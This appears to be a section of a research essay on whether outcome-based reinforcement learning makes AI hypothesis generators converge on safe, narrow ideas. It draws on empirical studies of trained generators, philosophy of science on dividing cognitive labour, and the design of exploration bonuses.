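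Developers could measure inheritance directly by training a generator on one set of problems and testing whether its bold proposals on another set succeed more often than before training. Reliably telling a 10% success rate from a 5% one would take several hundred proposals before training and again after.

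## What happened when generators were trained on results

Si and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B, an open language model, on two tasks and rewarded it purely for test results. Their work is about the most direct evidence on whether such rewards produce caution. The model's average reward rose on both tasks, but its highest reward did not. By the end of one run, nearly all its proposals were versions of two simple ideas.

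One task was to improve the mathematics recipe, with accuracy as the reward. The other was to improve a recipe for pre-training a 124-million-parameter model to predict web text. After 25 minutes of pre-training, the team measured the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts better, and used 1/loss as the reward.

The generator wrote reasoning and then an idea in plain language. A second system, the executor, received only the idea. It drafted ten versions of the code change, made up to two attempts to repair any that didn't fit the existing code, and ran the first one that fit. If the experiment crashed, the idea earned 0.

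### The average rose and the best did not

| | Mathematics task | Pre-training task |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of training | 40 | 68 |
| Ideas per round | 256 | 128 |
| Average reward at the start | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.343 | 0.246 |
| Reward for leaving the recipe unchanged | 0.480 | 0.307 |
| Trend in the highest reward | none clear | none clear |

Even after training, the average proposal scored lower than the unmodified pre-training recipe, whose loss of 3.255 gives a score of 0.307 (1/3.255).

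Most of the improvement on the pre-training task probably came from fewer ideas crashing. If every idea that ran had exactly matched the old recipe, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63% of the ideas ran, and 0.246 would mean 80%. Some of the rise may have come from fewer harmful changes, since an idea can run and still make the model worse. Very little can have come from improvements on the old recipe, because even the best recipe the team found by other means would have earned only 0.318.

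In the pre-training run, the generator came to propose mostly two ideas. The first replaces RMSNorm with LayerNorm, another standard method of rescaling the numbers inside a network. The second averages the model's parameters over several stages of its training. The generator was already narrow before it was trained, when these two ideas made up 51 of its 128 proposals (40%). After the last round of training, they made up 119 of 128 (93%).

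This is diversity collapse, and it is also drift toward safe ideas if "safe" means likely to earn a reward. But any idea that ran earned a reward, so an idea could be safe in this sense without improving anything. The two ideas also had some value. The best pre-training recipe, found in a separate search, included parameter averaging along with changes to the network architecture and carefully chosen settings.

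The generator's reasoning also became much shorter, while the ideas stayed about the same length. Si and colleagues compared the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning and the 30% with the shortest over the first 20 rounds, and found that those with longer reasoning produced working code less often. They hypothesise that longer reasoning goes with more complex ideas, which are harder to implement, so training favoured shorter reasoning. This fits the data but is inferred from a correlation. The team also tried three quick remedies, including a penalty for repeating earlier ideas, and stopped them early when none showed a clear gain.

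### A crash cost far more than a breakthrough earned

The pre-training reward made caution almost inevitable. A crash lowered the reward by 0.307 compared with leaving the recipe unchanged. The best recipe from the search lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.141, which raised the reward by about 0.011. A crash therefore lowered the reward by about 27 times as much as the best recipe raised it.

A breakthrough mattered little in the scores that drive the update. Suppose that in a batch, 63% of the ideas run and match the old recipe, and the rest crash.

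| What the idea does | Reward | Score after group-relative training's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | −1.31 |
| Matches the old recipe | 0.307 | +0.76 |
| Matches the best recipe from the search | 0.318 | +0.84 |

In this environment, an idea that changes nothing scores almost as well as the best recipe found. Yet that recipe was a large advance by a more natural measure, the time taken to reach a fixed target loss. It cut that time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, a 45% reduction, while raising the reward by less than 4%. Premise 2 of the argument for drift, that the reward reflects less of a bold idea's value than of a safe one's, clearly holds for this reward.

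A generator maximising this reward would choose a potential breakthrough over a change certain to match the old recipe only if the breakthrough ran at least 96.5% of the time. Few ambitious changes to unfamiliar code are that reliable. Rewarding the time saved, or the drop in loss below the old recipe, would have changed this calculation without changing the executor or the training method.

The reward was much less lopsided on the mathematics task, where a crash lowered it by 0.48 and the best recipe from the search raised it by 0.214. A breakthrough of that size was therefore worth trying if it ran more than 69% of the time. In a batch where about half the ideas crash, the breakthrough would score +1.84, compared with +0.95 for matching the old recipe. The highest reward failed to rise on this task too, so the size of the crash penalty can't be the whole explanation unless the generator's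 ambitious ideas crashed very often.

### Search in the same environments

Si and colleagues also tried evolutionary search, which learns from results by changing the prompt rather than the model's parameters. In the first round, a language model proposes a batch of ideas and the executor tests them. In the second, half of the proposals are variants that combine ideas that beat the old recipe. For the other half, the model is given a random selection of earlier ideas and has to propose something completely different. The share of variants grows each round after that.

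Within ten rounds, search produced a mathematics recipe that reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the original. The best student in a Stanford course that assigned the same task reached 68.8%. Search also produced the pre-training recipe that took 19.7 minutes, but human experts had cut the time to 2.1 minutes by December 2025.

This comparison doesn't show that search beats training, because the searches used Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are stronger than the trained model, Qwen3-30B. Without any search, the best of 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 60.4% on the mathematics task. The best of 50 from Qwen3-235B, a much larger relative of the trained model, reached 50.2%, although GPT-5 wrote the code in that case. Search did need far fewer experiments on the mathematics task, where each search tested 500 ideas and the training run tested about 10,000.

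In one comparison, the team held the model fixed, running GPT-5 on the pre-training task with and without search and giving both the same number of ideas. Search was clearly better from the second round onward, so showing a model its earlier results can improve its best idea. A fair test of training would need the same comparison with Qwen3-30B.

The search could also get stuck. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found its best mathematics recipe early, by removing two components from the standard training algorithm and tuning the settings. It built on that recipe in every later round but never improved on it. GPT-5 also levelled off early, and only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving. The 69.4% result came from simplification and careful tuning, so simple ideas can be the best ones available.

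The searches also provide a rough check on whether bolder ideas produce better results in this kind of work. A language model sorted the proposals into tuning, which only changes existing settings, and algorithmic ideas, which need new code. The table gives the losses for the pre-training task, where lower is better.

| Model | Tuning ideas, average | Tuning ideas, best | Algorithmic ideas, average | Algorithmic ideas, best |
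|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

Algorithmic ideas were worse on average for all three models, though their best results were equal or slightly better. That small lead is partly because there were many more algorithmic ideas, which gave more chances of a good one. Unlike the bold hypotheses in the running example, which have the higher average value, algorithmic ideas on this task had a lower one, at least as the reward measured it, so a generator that moved away from them would have been following the reward correctly.

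The results were different on the mathematics task. For GPT-5, tuning and algorithmic ideas had nearly the same average accuracy (45.0% and 44.5%), but the best algorithmic idea reached 60.0%, compared with 50.2% for the best tuning idea. With Claude 4.5 Opus, algorithmic ideas had both the higher average and the higher best accuracy. Whether bolder ideas score higher can evidently differ between two tasks in the same field, even with the same executor.

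### Varied wording, fewer methods

A generator's proposals can narrow without looking repetitive. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained generators on software project histories, which record what engineers changed and whether it helped. They first trained each generator to imitate successful changes. They then trained a verifier, a model that predicts from past results how well a proposal will do, and used its predictions as the reward in group-relative training. Nobody tested the generators' own ideas during training, so the rewards depended on predicted outcomes.

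Zou and colleagues took one of their datasets from the public leaderboard that Si and colleagues had used for their pre-training task. They sorted the changes into five families: the optimizer, the network's architecture, its attention mechanism, its loss function and low-level system code. They then asked a small generator, with half a billion parameters, for eight proposals in each of 28 test situations.

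After training, the wording of the proposals was nearly as varied as before. Measures of vocabulary and phrasing changed by 2% to 8%, compared with 18% to 29% for measures of the range of methods. The same pattern appeared, less strongly, in a company's recommender system and in work on the compiler for the Rust programming language.

| Setting | Share of the most common family, before and after | Number of families among eight proposals, before and after |
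|---|---|---|
| Pre-training leaderboard | 41.5% → 62.1% | 3.68 → 3.00 |
| Recommender system | 42.0% → 50.0% | 3.05 → 2.54 |
| Rust compiler | 23.3% → 26.2% | 4.62 → 4.42 |

The effects go in the same direction in all three cases, but their sizes are uncertain because the narrowing on the Rust compiler is slight and the leaderboard test set is small.

*Beneath the Diff* (2026) cites a similar study, in which models set each other problems that kept varying on the surface while the underlying patterns collapsed. A developer who monitors only the wording of proposals could easily miss such a collapse. But *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) cites earlier work on storytelling and idea generation in which models trained to be helpful lost most of their variety in individual words as well.

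The generator's average reward and the reward of its best proposal out of eight both rose on new situations from the leaderboard task it had trained on. On a related task with a larger model, the average fell slightly and the best of eight hardly changed. Training had directly optimised these rewards, which are the verifier's predictions, so the gain on the familiar task may overstate the real improvement.

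A separate measure, which doesn't rely on predicted rewards, compares the proposals with what engineers did next. Before the reinforcement learning, at least one of the eight proposals belonged to a correct family in 18 of the 23 situations with a known answer. Afterwards, the number fell to 16. That drop is too small to prove harm, but there is no sign here that the narrowing helped.

Zou and colleagues then tested whether the verifier's mistakes caused the narrowing. They added random noise to its predictions, trained a generator at each noise level, and measured how often the verifier ranked two past changes correctly.

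| Verifier's accuracy | Share of the most common family after training |
|---|---|
| 55% | 49.1% |
| 67% | 58.8% |
| 83% | 62.5% |

The more accurate verifier led to more narrowing, so the verifier's errors are unlikely to be the cause, and a better predictor would not fix the problem. But accuracy itself may not be the cause either. Noise obscures any consistent difference in reward between families, so training with a noisy reward is less likely to favour one of them. If the reward had favoured a different family, reducing the noise would presumably also have increased narrowing.

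In the recommender system, changes to the loss function were the most common kind in the company's records, and training made the generator propose them even more often. The changes with the largest gains were more often of less common kinds. Zou and colleagues suggest that adjusting the loss function quickly improves the measured result, while modelling a user's several interests may bring a smaller gain at first and more over time. This is close to the argument that rewards cause drift toward safe ideas, but they offer it as an illustration and did not measure how long each kind of change took to produce gains.

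A narrow generator can still be useful. The company's engineers applied no remedy for the narrowing and had a coding program carry out the trained generator's proposals. The generator's top proposal improved the system's loss 68% of the time, compared with 32% for human experts and 31% for GPT-5.5. This test counts any improvement, however small, as a success, so it favours safe proposals, but a company that wants one reliable improvement soon would still choose the narrow generator.

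Narrowing may do harm only when the generator has to keep finding improvements. Zou and colleagues simulated 30 rounds on the leaderboard data. In each round, they drew a family according to how often the generator proposed it, and credited the generator with the largest unused past improvement in that family. The narrowed generator spent about nine of the 30 rounds on families with no unused improvements left. A version with a correction for common families gained 25% more in total. The simulation overstates both versions' gains because it assumes that a generator that picks the right family will also find the right change.

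### A weak executor or the wrong objective

Si and colleagues' result has two main rival explanations. The first is that the executor was too weak to program complex ideas, so those ideas crashed and the generator learned to avoid complexity. Si and colleagues report that most of these failures involved complicated changes or unsupported software packages, and that many promising ideas never ran.

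The second explanation is that training did exactly what its objective required. If a generator proposes idea 1 with probability π₁, idea 2 with probability π₂ and so on, and the ideas have average rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, then

average reward = π₁r₁ + π₂r₂ + …

This sum can't exceed the largest single r, and it reaches that value only if the generator always proposes ideas with that r. If one idea earns 0.310 on average and another earns 0.309, the best policy under this objective is to propose the first every time. In practice, training usually stops before that point, and developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. But the objective favors a single idea even when the executor is perfect.

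*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says that maximising expected reward inherently favours this kind of collapse. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of how group-relative training and two related methods change a language model's probabilities over time.

The two explanations partly answer different questions. The objective explains why the generator narrowed at all, and the executor helps explain why it narrowed to ideas that were easy to program. With a better executor, the generator might have settled on a more ambitious idea and repeated that.

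Some evidence suggests that the executor was not the only cause. Zou and colleagues' generators narrowed even though their training involved no executor. In the pre-training searches, algorithmic ideas did worse on average than tuning ideas even when they ran, although clumsy programming could explain some of that gap. The starting model may also have had too little variety, as Si and colleagues mention. Before any training, 40% of proposals went to two ideas, which suggests that this played a part.

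To separate the explanations, researchers could train the same generator four times, pairing each of two executors (the original and a much stronger one) with each of two objectives (the ordinary one and one that rewards the best idea in each batch). If the executor was the obstacle, the stronger one should raise the highest reward even under the ordinary objective. If the objective was the obstacle, changing it should raise the highest reward even with the original executor. If the highest reward rises only when both are changed, both were obstacles. If it doesn't rise even then, the starting model is the most likely obstacle.

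Four runs would be expensive. At 1,024 processors for 25 minutes per round, one pre-training run of 68 rounds takes up to about 29,000 processor-hours. Two cheaper checks would already tell us a lot:

- Programmers could carry out a random sample of the ideas that crashed early in training. If hardly any of them beat the old recipe, the executor was not hiding much.
- Developers could give a crashed idea the same reward as an unchanged recipe, 0.307 instead of 0. This removes the penalty for ambition but keeps the executor and the objective. If the generator still narrowed to the same two ideas, the penalty was not what drove it there.

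Under the second check, an idea that crashed would earn a higher reward than one that ran and did harm, so the generator might learn to propose ideas that cannot run.

### Runs that raised the best result

Training on results can improve the best result a model finds. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* trained an open model with about 120 billion parameters on one problem at a time, using TTT-Discover, a method that gives extra weight to high rewards. Each run had 50 rounds of 512 attempts and cost about $500. These runs produced new best results on almost every problem tested. On one type of processor, the model's program for a standard computation ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in a competition. The model also slightly improved the best known bound for a number theory problem posed by Paul Erdős.

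*ThetaEvolve* (2025) had already reported gains with a much smaller model, of 8 billion parameters, which improved the best known results on two open mathematics problems, including one about packing circles. Across two models and four problems, search with training consistently did better than search without it. The trained model also made faster progress in search without further training, including on problems it had not trained on.

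TTT-Discover gave 0 to solutions that failed a validity check, and ThetaEvolve penalised the model for resubmitting an earlier program without trying to improve it. So giving failures nothing does not by itself stop progress. Both methods also differ from Si and colleagues' in several ways. The model writes the solution as code itself, so no separate executor can misread the idea. Many attempts start from an earlier solution, which lets improvements build up, whereas Si and colleagues' generator always started from the original recipe. TTT-Discover also has a different objective.

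*Learning to Discover at Test Time* gives the objective as one reason for departing from the standard method, warning that a model trained on average reward can settle on safe actions that score well. It also notes that cutting a running time from 2,000 to 1,900 microseconds might take a breakthrough yet barely change the reward. The same flattening occurred with 1/loss in the pre-training task. The successes support the view that the objective matters, but they don't show how much it contributed compared with reusing earlier solutions.

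They also don't show that the models avoided narrowing. Concentrating on a single approach can work for a system that needs one excellent solution to one problem, provided it has found a good approach first, but it doesn't work for a hypothesis generator that many scientists use on different questions.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, trained a generator on something closer to open-ended research. They extracted the goal and main idea from about 100,000 computer science papers and trained a predictor to estimate which of five citation levels an idea would reach. The predictor was right 48% of the time, and they used its predictions as the reward for the generator. When the generated ideas were judged against real papers with the same goals, the share rated as having impact rose from 31% for the original model to 52%. That share could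 rise whether the ideas became more varied or less, so the result doesn't show whether the generator narrowed. The reward was also a prediction of popularity, so a generator could raise it by proposing fashionable ideas.

Apart from the citation study, these systems proposed changes to code or solutions to well-defined problems, which a computer could score in minutes or hours. None of them learned from tests of hypotheses about nature. The experiments also lacked the long delays described in the argument for drift, so they bear mainly on what happens when bold ideas fail often. Their failures were unusual too, because a program can crash from a typing error that reveals nothing about the idea behind it, whereas researchers learn something about a drug when it fails to slow a tumour.

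Si and colleagues also did not test whether their best recipes would help larger models or work on other data.

### Whether training narrows what a model can solve

The failure of the highest reward to rise is part of a wider dispute about reinforcement learning. Researchers who train models on mathematics often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is right. It is the success-or-failure version of best-of-k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

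pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k for large k. Suppose a model solves question A on 30% of attempts and question B on 5%. It solves 17.5% of the questions on average with one attempt each, and almost certainly solves both with a hundred attempts each. If training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@100 falls to 50% because the model no longer solves B.

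Si and colleagues compare their result with this pattern, citing a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, as evidence that pass@k can stagnate or fall after training. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) lists the Yue study among four that found models solving a narrower range of tasks. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) describes the same trend on single problems, where continued training pushes a model toward one standard solution. The pessimistic interpretation is that training mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, at the expense of rarer ones.

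However, trained models sometimes do things the original could not. One model that Wu and colleagues tested learned to answer some questions it had previously failed, although it lost the ability to answer a larger number. The model in *ThetaEvolve* became better at improving solutions to problems outside its training, which is hard to explain if it had only learned to repeat familiar answers. That model could build on earlier solutions, so the limits of a single attempt mattered less.

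Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to be able to solve a problem. With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer to a mathematics question through faulty reasoning, especially if the answer is a small whole number. A high pass@k before training may therefore include lucky guesses, and it wouldn't matter if training removed them. Pass@k can also hide an improvement that is as good as a new ability for anyone using the model. If training raises the chance of a correct solution from one in a billion to one in ten, pass@k with a large enough k would be high both before and after training.

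How much it matters that a hypothesis generator produces a narrower range of ideas depends on how many proposals people can afford to test. A laboratory with money for ten experiments loses nothing if its generator no longer produces the good idea that would have come up on the thousandth attempt, and it gains if the first ten are better. But if a hundred laboratories ask the same generator about the same disease and each test ten of its proposals, they run a thousand experiments in total, and many of them will test the same few ideas if the generator's range has narrowed.

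## How much safe work a research programme needs

Premise 4 of the argument for drift is that a generator's lean toward safe hypotheses leaves inquiry worse off. The running example can't be used to test this, because its bold hypotheses are always worth more on average than its safe ones, however many of each people have already tried. The best programme in the example would therefore contain no safe hypotheses, and few scientists would run a field that way. The example leaves out what safe work contributes to bold work, the resources that tests use, and how little a tenth worker adds to an idea that nine others are already pursuing.

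### What routine work makes possible

The best-known defence of routine research comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He called most research "normal science". Its practitioners accept a shared framework, or paradigm, and solve puzzles within it, often with a good idea of the answer in advance. Kuhn thought this narrow work eventually leads scientists to replace the framework, because only people who have worked out in detail what a theory predicts can recognise an anomaly, a result that doesn't fit.

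Routine work can expose anomalies, and Mercury's orbit is a standard example. The orbit turns about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) more per century than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. Astronomers could find such a small discrepancy only through long observation and laborious calculation. Einstein's general relativity explained it in 1915. But cases like this don't show how much routine work a field needs.

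Some projects are valuable even though they are almost certain to succeed. *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) mentions Cochrane reviews, which pool the existing studies of a medical treatment, and the Human Genome Project. When the genome project began in 1990, existing techniques were good enough to guarantee eventual success, and the main doubt was whether it would take longer than the planned 15 years. Researchers completed a working draft in ten years.

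Franzoni and Stephan also warn against assuming that a familiar line of research is safe. James Allison spent years on an antibody that releases a brake on the immune system's response to cancer, and he persisted when clinicians were sceptical of the whole approach and drug companies had lost interest. US regulators approved the antibody in 2011, and Allison shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. If a generator had proposed the next step in his programme, the proposal would have looked incremental even though it was bold.

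The case for safe work is stronger if bold hypotheses are rarely true. Nobody has a good estimate of how often they are true, partly because many failures go unpublished. In the running example, bold hypotheses have a higher average value than safe ones only if more than 2% of them succeed. At the assumed success rate of 5%, they have a higher average value per dollar only if testing one costs less than 2.5 times as much as testing a safe one.

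When tests are imperfect, a low rate of true hypotheses also means that a larger share of the confirmed ones are false. Suppose a test confirms 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. If five of a hundred bold hypotheses are true, the test confirms four of them, along with about five of the 95 false ones, so more than half of the confirmed hypotheses are false. If 80 of a hundred safe hypotheses are true, the test confirms 64 of them and one false one. A programme that tests many bold ideas therefore needs people to repeat the successful tests, which is incremental work.

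### Theories nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has given one of the main arguments on the other side, which Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) explain in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*. In the past, scientists repeatedly chose the most promising theory they could think of, while failing to think of another that later scientists would accept. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), he adds that professional careers, peer review and large-scale projects have made unorthodox theorising harder than it used to be.

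If he is right, a shortage of bold hypotheses does harm that is hard to detect. When a laboratory decides that its safe proposals are better value than its other proposals, it can't take into account a theory that nobody has proposed.

*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* disputes Stanford's history. It denies that the record shows plausible unconceived theories in particular domains of science, though it accepts that defenders of current theories should provide evidence against unconceived ones. The case for seeking radical alternatives also depends on how good today's theories are. In *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*, Dellsén discusses Stanford's argument that people who think current theories are roughly true have little reason to encourage radical alternatives. This argument seems to overlook that a determined search that found no good rival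 would also be evidence for the current theory. It is also about fundamental theories, so it applies much less to a generator that proposes drug targets or changes to code.

Adrian Currie's argument, by contrast, is about particular fields. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, Currie distinguishes "cold" searches, which work methodically through solutions close to the familiar ones, from "hot" searches, which jump to distant ones. He thinks scientific institutions mostly encourage cold searches, but that research on threats to the whole human species needs hot ones because such threats are complex, improbable and largely unprecedented. When researchers know very little about where the good solutions are, searching far from familiar ones may be no riskier than searching near them.

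Currie calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives suit the problem it faces, so he doesn't recommend boldness everywhere. On that view, the right share of safe work differs between fields. He also distinguishes a community's creativity from that of its members. Cautious researchers can collectively explore a wide range of ideas if their starting points are very different, while adventurous ones may achieve little if nobody remembers what they tried.

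### The best bet for one and the best division for all

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Kitcher examines how a community should divide its members between a more promising approach and a less promising one. He imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. Each is more likely to find it with X-ray crystallography than by guessing and building models. Because they are rational, they all choose crystallography, and nobody tries the other method even if it is the one that would have worked.

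His argument depends on diminishing returns. In one version, the chance that a method succeeds with n workers is

p(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers and k is how quickly it responds to extra ones. Each new worker adds less than the one before.

Suppose ten workers choose between two methods, both with k = 0.5. The better method has p = 0.8 and the poorer one has p = 0.3. Kitcher simplified his algebra by assuming that two methods can't both succeed, but in this example they succeed or fail independently.

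| Workers on the better method | Workers on the poorer method | Better method succeeds | Poorer method succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 79.5% | 0% | 79.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 79.1% | 11.8% | 81.6% |
| 8 | 2 | 78.5% | 19.0% | 82.6% |
| 7 | 3 | 77.6% | 23.3% | 82.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 76.0% | 25.9% | 82.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 73.4% | 27.5% | 80.7% |

The best division puts seven workers on the better method and three on the poorer one. A tenth worker on the better method would raise its chance of success by less than half a percentage point. As the first worker on the poorer method, she would give it an 11.8% chance, which helps whenever the better method fails. Still, dividing the work gains only 3.3 percentage points over putting everyone on the better method.

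Someone who only wants to be using a successful method has no reason to switch to the poorer one. A person working alone has a 31.5% chance of success with the better method and an 11.8% chance with the poorer one. If nine others already use the better method, the chance is 79.5% for a person who joins them and still 11.8% for a person who uses the poorer method alone.

Kitcher's best-known suggestion is that ambition can correct this. Suppose each successful method earns a prize, and everyone who used it has an equal chance of winning. If all ten researchers use the better method, each has a 7.9% chance, so one can do better by switching to the other method, where the chance is 11.8%. A second also gains by switching, from 8.8% to 9.5%. A third stays, because switching would lower the chance from 9.8% to 7.8%. The group ends up with eight on the better method and two on the other, which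 is almost as good as the best division.

This result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If there is only one prize, and a coin toss awards it when both methods succeed, the first person to leave has only a 7.1% chance of winning it, so nobody does. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg have objected more broadly that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes how such models behave, according to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of their project.

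An ordinary outcome-based reward doesn't correct for crowding, because a proposal gets the same reward however many similar proposals are in the batch. When Si and colleagues' generator converged on two ideas, crowding did not reduce the reward for either. Developers would have to add a correction, for instance by rewarding a set of hypotheses as a whole.

Kitcher also considers a choice between two theories, only one of which is true. Let q₁ and q₂ be their probabilities, with q₁ the larger, and let p be the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. The community gains u₁ if everyone has worked on the true theory and loses u₁ if everyone has worked on the false one. If it divides its effort and settles the question, it gains a smaller amount, u₂. Dividing the work is then better when

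p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If the two theories have probabilities of 55% and 45%, p × u₂ has to exceed only a tenth of u₁. If they have probabilities of 95% and 5%, it has to exceed nine tenths, so the community should usually have everyone work on the more probable theory. The argument therefore supports work on a less probable theory much more strongly when the two probabilities are close. But it assumes that both theories would be equally valuable if true. If a bold theory would be much more valuable, having a minority work on it could be justified even at a lower probability.

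Kitcher gives continental drift as an example. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did, even if the evidence made their choice look unreasonable.

### Waiting for others to take the risk

Erich Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman argue, as O'Connor notes, that even researchers who agree that someone should test the bold ideas may prefer that someone else do it. The results of a risky experiment are available to everyone, but the person who runs it bears the risk.

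In the running example, suppose a bold success worth 40 benefits ten laboratories equally, whichever of them ran the test, while a safe success benefits only the laboratory that achieved it. A laboratory that tests a bold hypothesis can expect to gain 0.2 (a 5% chance of its share of 4) and gives up the 0.8 it could expect from testing a safe one. The ten laboratories together can expect to gain 2 from the bold test, but each does better by leaving it to the others.

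In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (2016), Kummerfeld and Zollman used computer simulations to challenge the view that science is most efficient when institutions leave scientists alone, and concluded that encouraging unpopular, risky work would improve results in some situations. People behave somewhat similarly in the laboratory. In *Bandits in the lab* (2021), Hoelzemann and Klein had volunteers learn about a shared unknown from their own and each other's experiments. The volunteers' choices were consistent with free-riding, although some were "lonely pioneers" who experimented when others did not.

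A generator's developer might wait for others to act, even though the generator itself doesn't. With these numbers, a company that rewards a generator only for the value the company can capture would give an average reward of 0.2 for a bold hypothesis and 0.8 for a safe one. Premise 2 would then hold even if the company measured its own gains perfectly.

It is less clear what a community should do about this. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman shows that a model community can maintain a division of labour if its members either see only some of each other's results or hold extreme beliefs, but that with both, they never reach agreement. However, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) found that limiting communication in such models no longer helps under other parameter values. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search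 and the division of cognitive labor* argues that deliberately seeking novel approaches is not necessarily the best way to search.

A research community may also find it hard to change how it works. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, model authors who choose between exploratory work and work designed for acceptance, and reviewers who choose between assessing papers carefully and relying on quick signals of quality. Under some conditions, acceptance-seeking and quick reviewing reinforce each other, so neither side gains by changing alone. Temporary support for exploration can have a lasting effect if it leads enough people to change at once. The model's numbers are only illustrative.

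### When many laboratories share one generator

A drift toward safe work may improve a research programme until it reaches its best mix of safe and risky work, but any further drift is a loss. In Gross and Bergstrom's model of hidden effort, for example, caution reduced output by about a fifth, but even the best level of risk was only one half. The best mix also depends on how many people are working on the problem.

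With the two methods above, a group of five workers should all use the better one, which gives a 73.4% chance that someone succeeds, compared with 72.8% if one of them switches. A group of ten should put three workers on the poorer method, and a group of twenty should put eight on it. If four laboratories with five workers each ask the same generator for advice, and it gives each the best plan for five, no laboratory has reason to complain. But all twenty workers then use the better method, and the chance that someone succeeds is 80.0%, compared with 85.8% if eight of them used the poorer one.

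Separate generators could make the same mistake if developers trained them in similar ways. Human advisers could too, but they differ in training and temperament, which probably makes their advice a little more varied.

The closest large-scale evidence comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). They analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences, and used a language model to identify the 310,957 that had used AI. They used a second model to represent every paper as a point, with papers on similar topics close together. They then drew random batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its furthest paper. This distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for other papers, and the difference appeared in all six disciplines and more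 than 70% of their subfields.

Individual scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. This resembles the conflict Kitcher described between the best choice for each person and the best result for the group.

Papers citing an AI paper covered a slightly wider range than those citing other papers, so the narrowing was not due to each AI paper inspiring a narrower range of later work. But the papers citing an AI paper cited each other 22% less. Hao and colleagues interpret this as many people gathering around the same popular problems without building on one another's work. They found that the availability of data best explained where AI gets used, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference.

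The study compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has become narrower. Hao and colleagues also say they can't fully establish cause and effect. The study covers AI tools in general, mostly conventional machine learning for analysing data, and not generators trained with outcome-based rewards. Those generators could also favour topics with plenty of data, because rewards are easiest to compute where data are abundant and tests are quick, but nobody has yet measured this.

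## Adding a bonus for exploration

An exploration bonus is extra reward that a proposal earns for being new, rare or surprising, on top of what it earns for its result:

total reward = outcome reward + weight × bonus

Developers add exploration bonuses to counter diversity collapse. Whether a bonus also produces bolder hypotheses depends on what it measures and how large it is relative to the outcome reward.

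### What the bonus measures

- An entropy bonus rewards the generator for staying uncertain about its wording. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability p to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The bonus is the entropy of these probabilities, the sum of −p log p. It is zero when the model is certain what comes next and highest when all tokens are equally likely.
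- A count-based bonus shrinks as the generator repeats itself. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, use min(1, √(1/N)), where N is how often the model has given the same answer to the same question. The bonus is 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth.
- A distance bonus is larger the less a proposal resembles earlier ones. A simple version is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier idea.
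- A surprise bonus depends on the test result. If people gave a hypothesis a probability p and the test confirms it, the bonus can be −log₂ p, the number of bits the success teaches them. Another version measures how far the result moves their beliefs.

The entropy, count and distance bonuses don't depend on test results, so a generator can earn them as easily with a worthless idea as with a good one. They don't measure boldness either. A generator that had never mentioned newts would earn the full count bonus for the safe prediction that a newly discovered newt has a heart.

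### How large the bonus has to be

Suppose, generously, that a developer can recognise bold hypotheses and gives the bonus only to these and to equally novel ideas that have no chance of success. The table shows average rewards in the running example, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Bonus | Safe | Bold | Novel, no chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |
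| 0.75, whatever the result | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 1, whatever the result | 0.8 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 15, only after a success | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

A bonus paid regardless of the result has to exceed 0.75 before bold ideas earn more than safe ones. With a bonus of 0.75, a novel idea that can't work earns 0.75, only 0.05 less than a bold one. With a bonus of 1, the idea that can't work earns more than a safe one.

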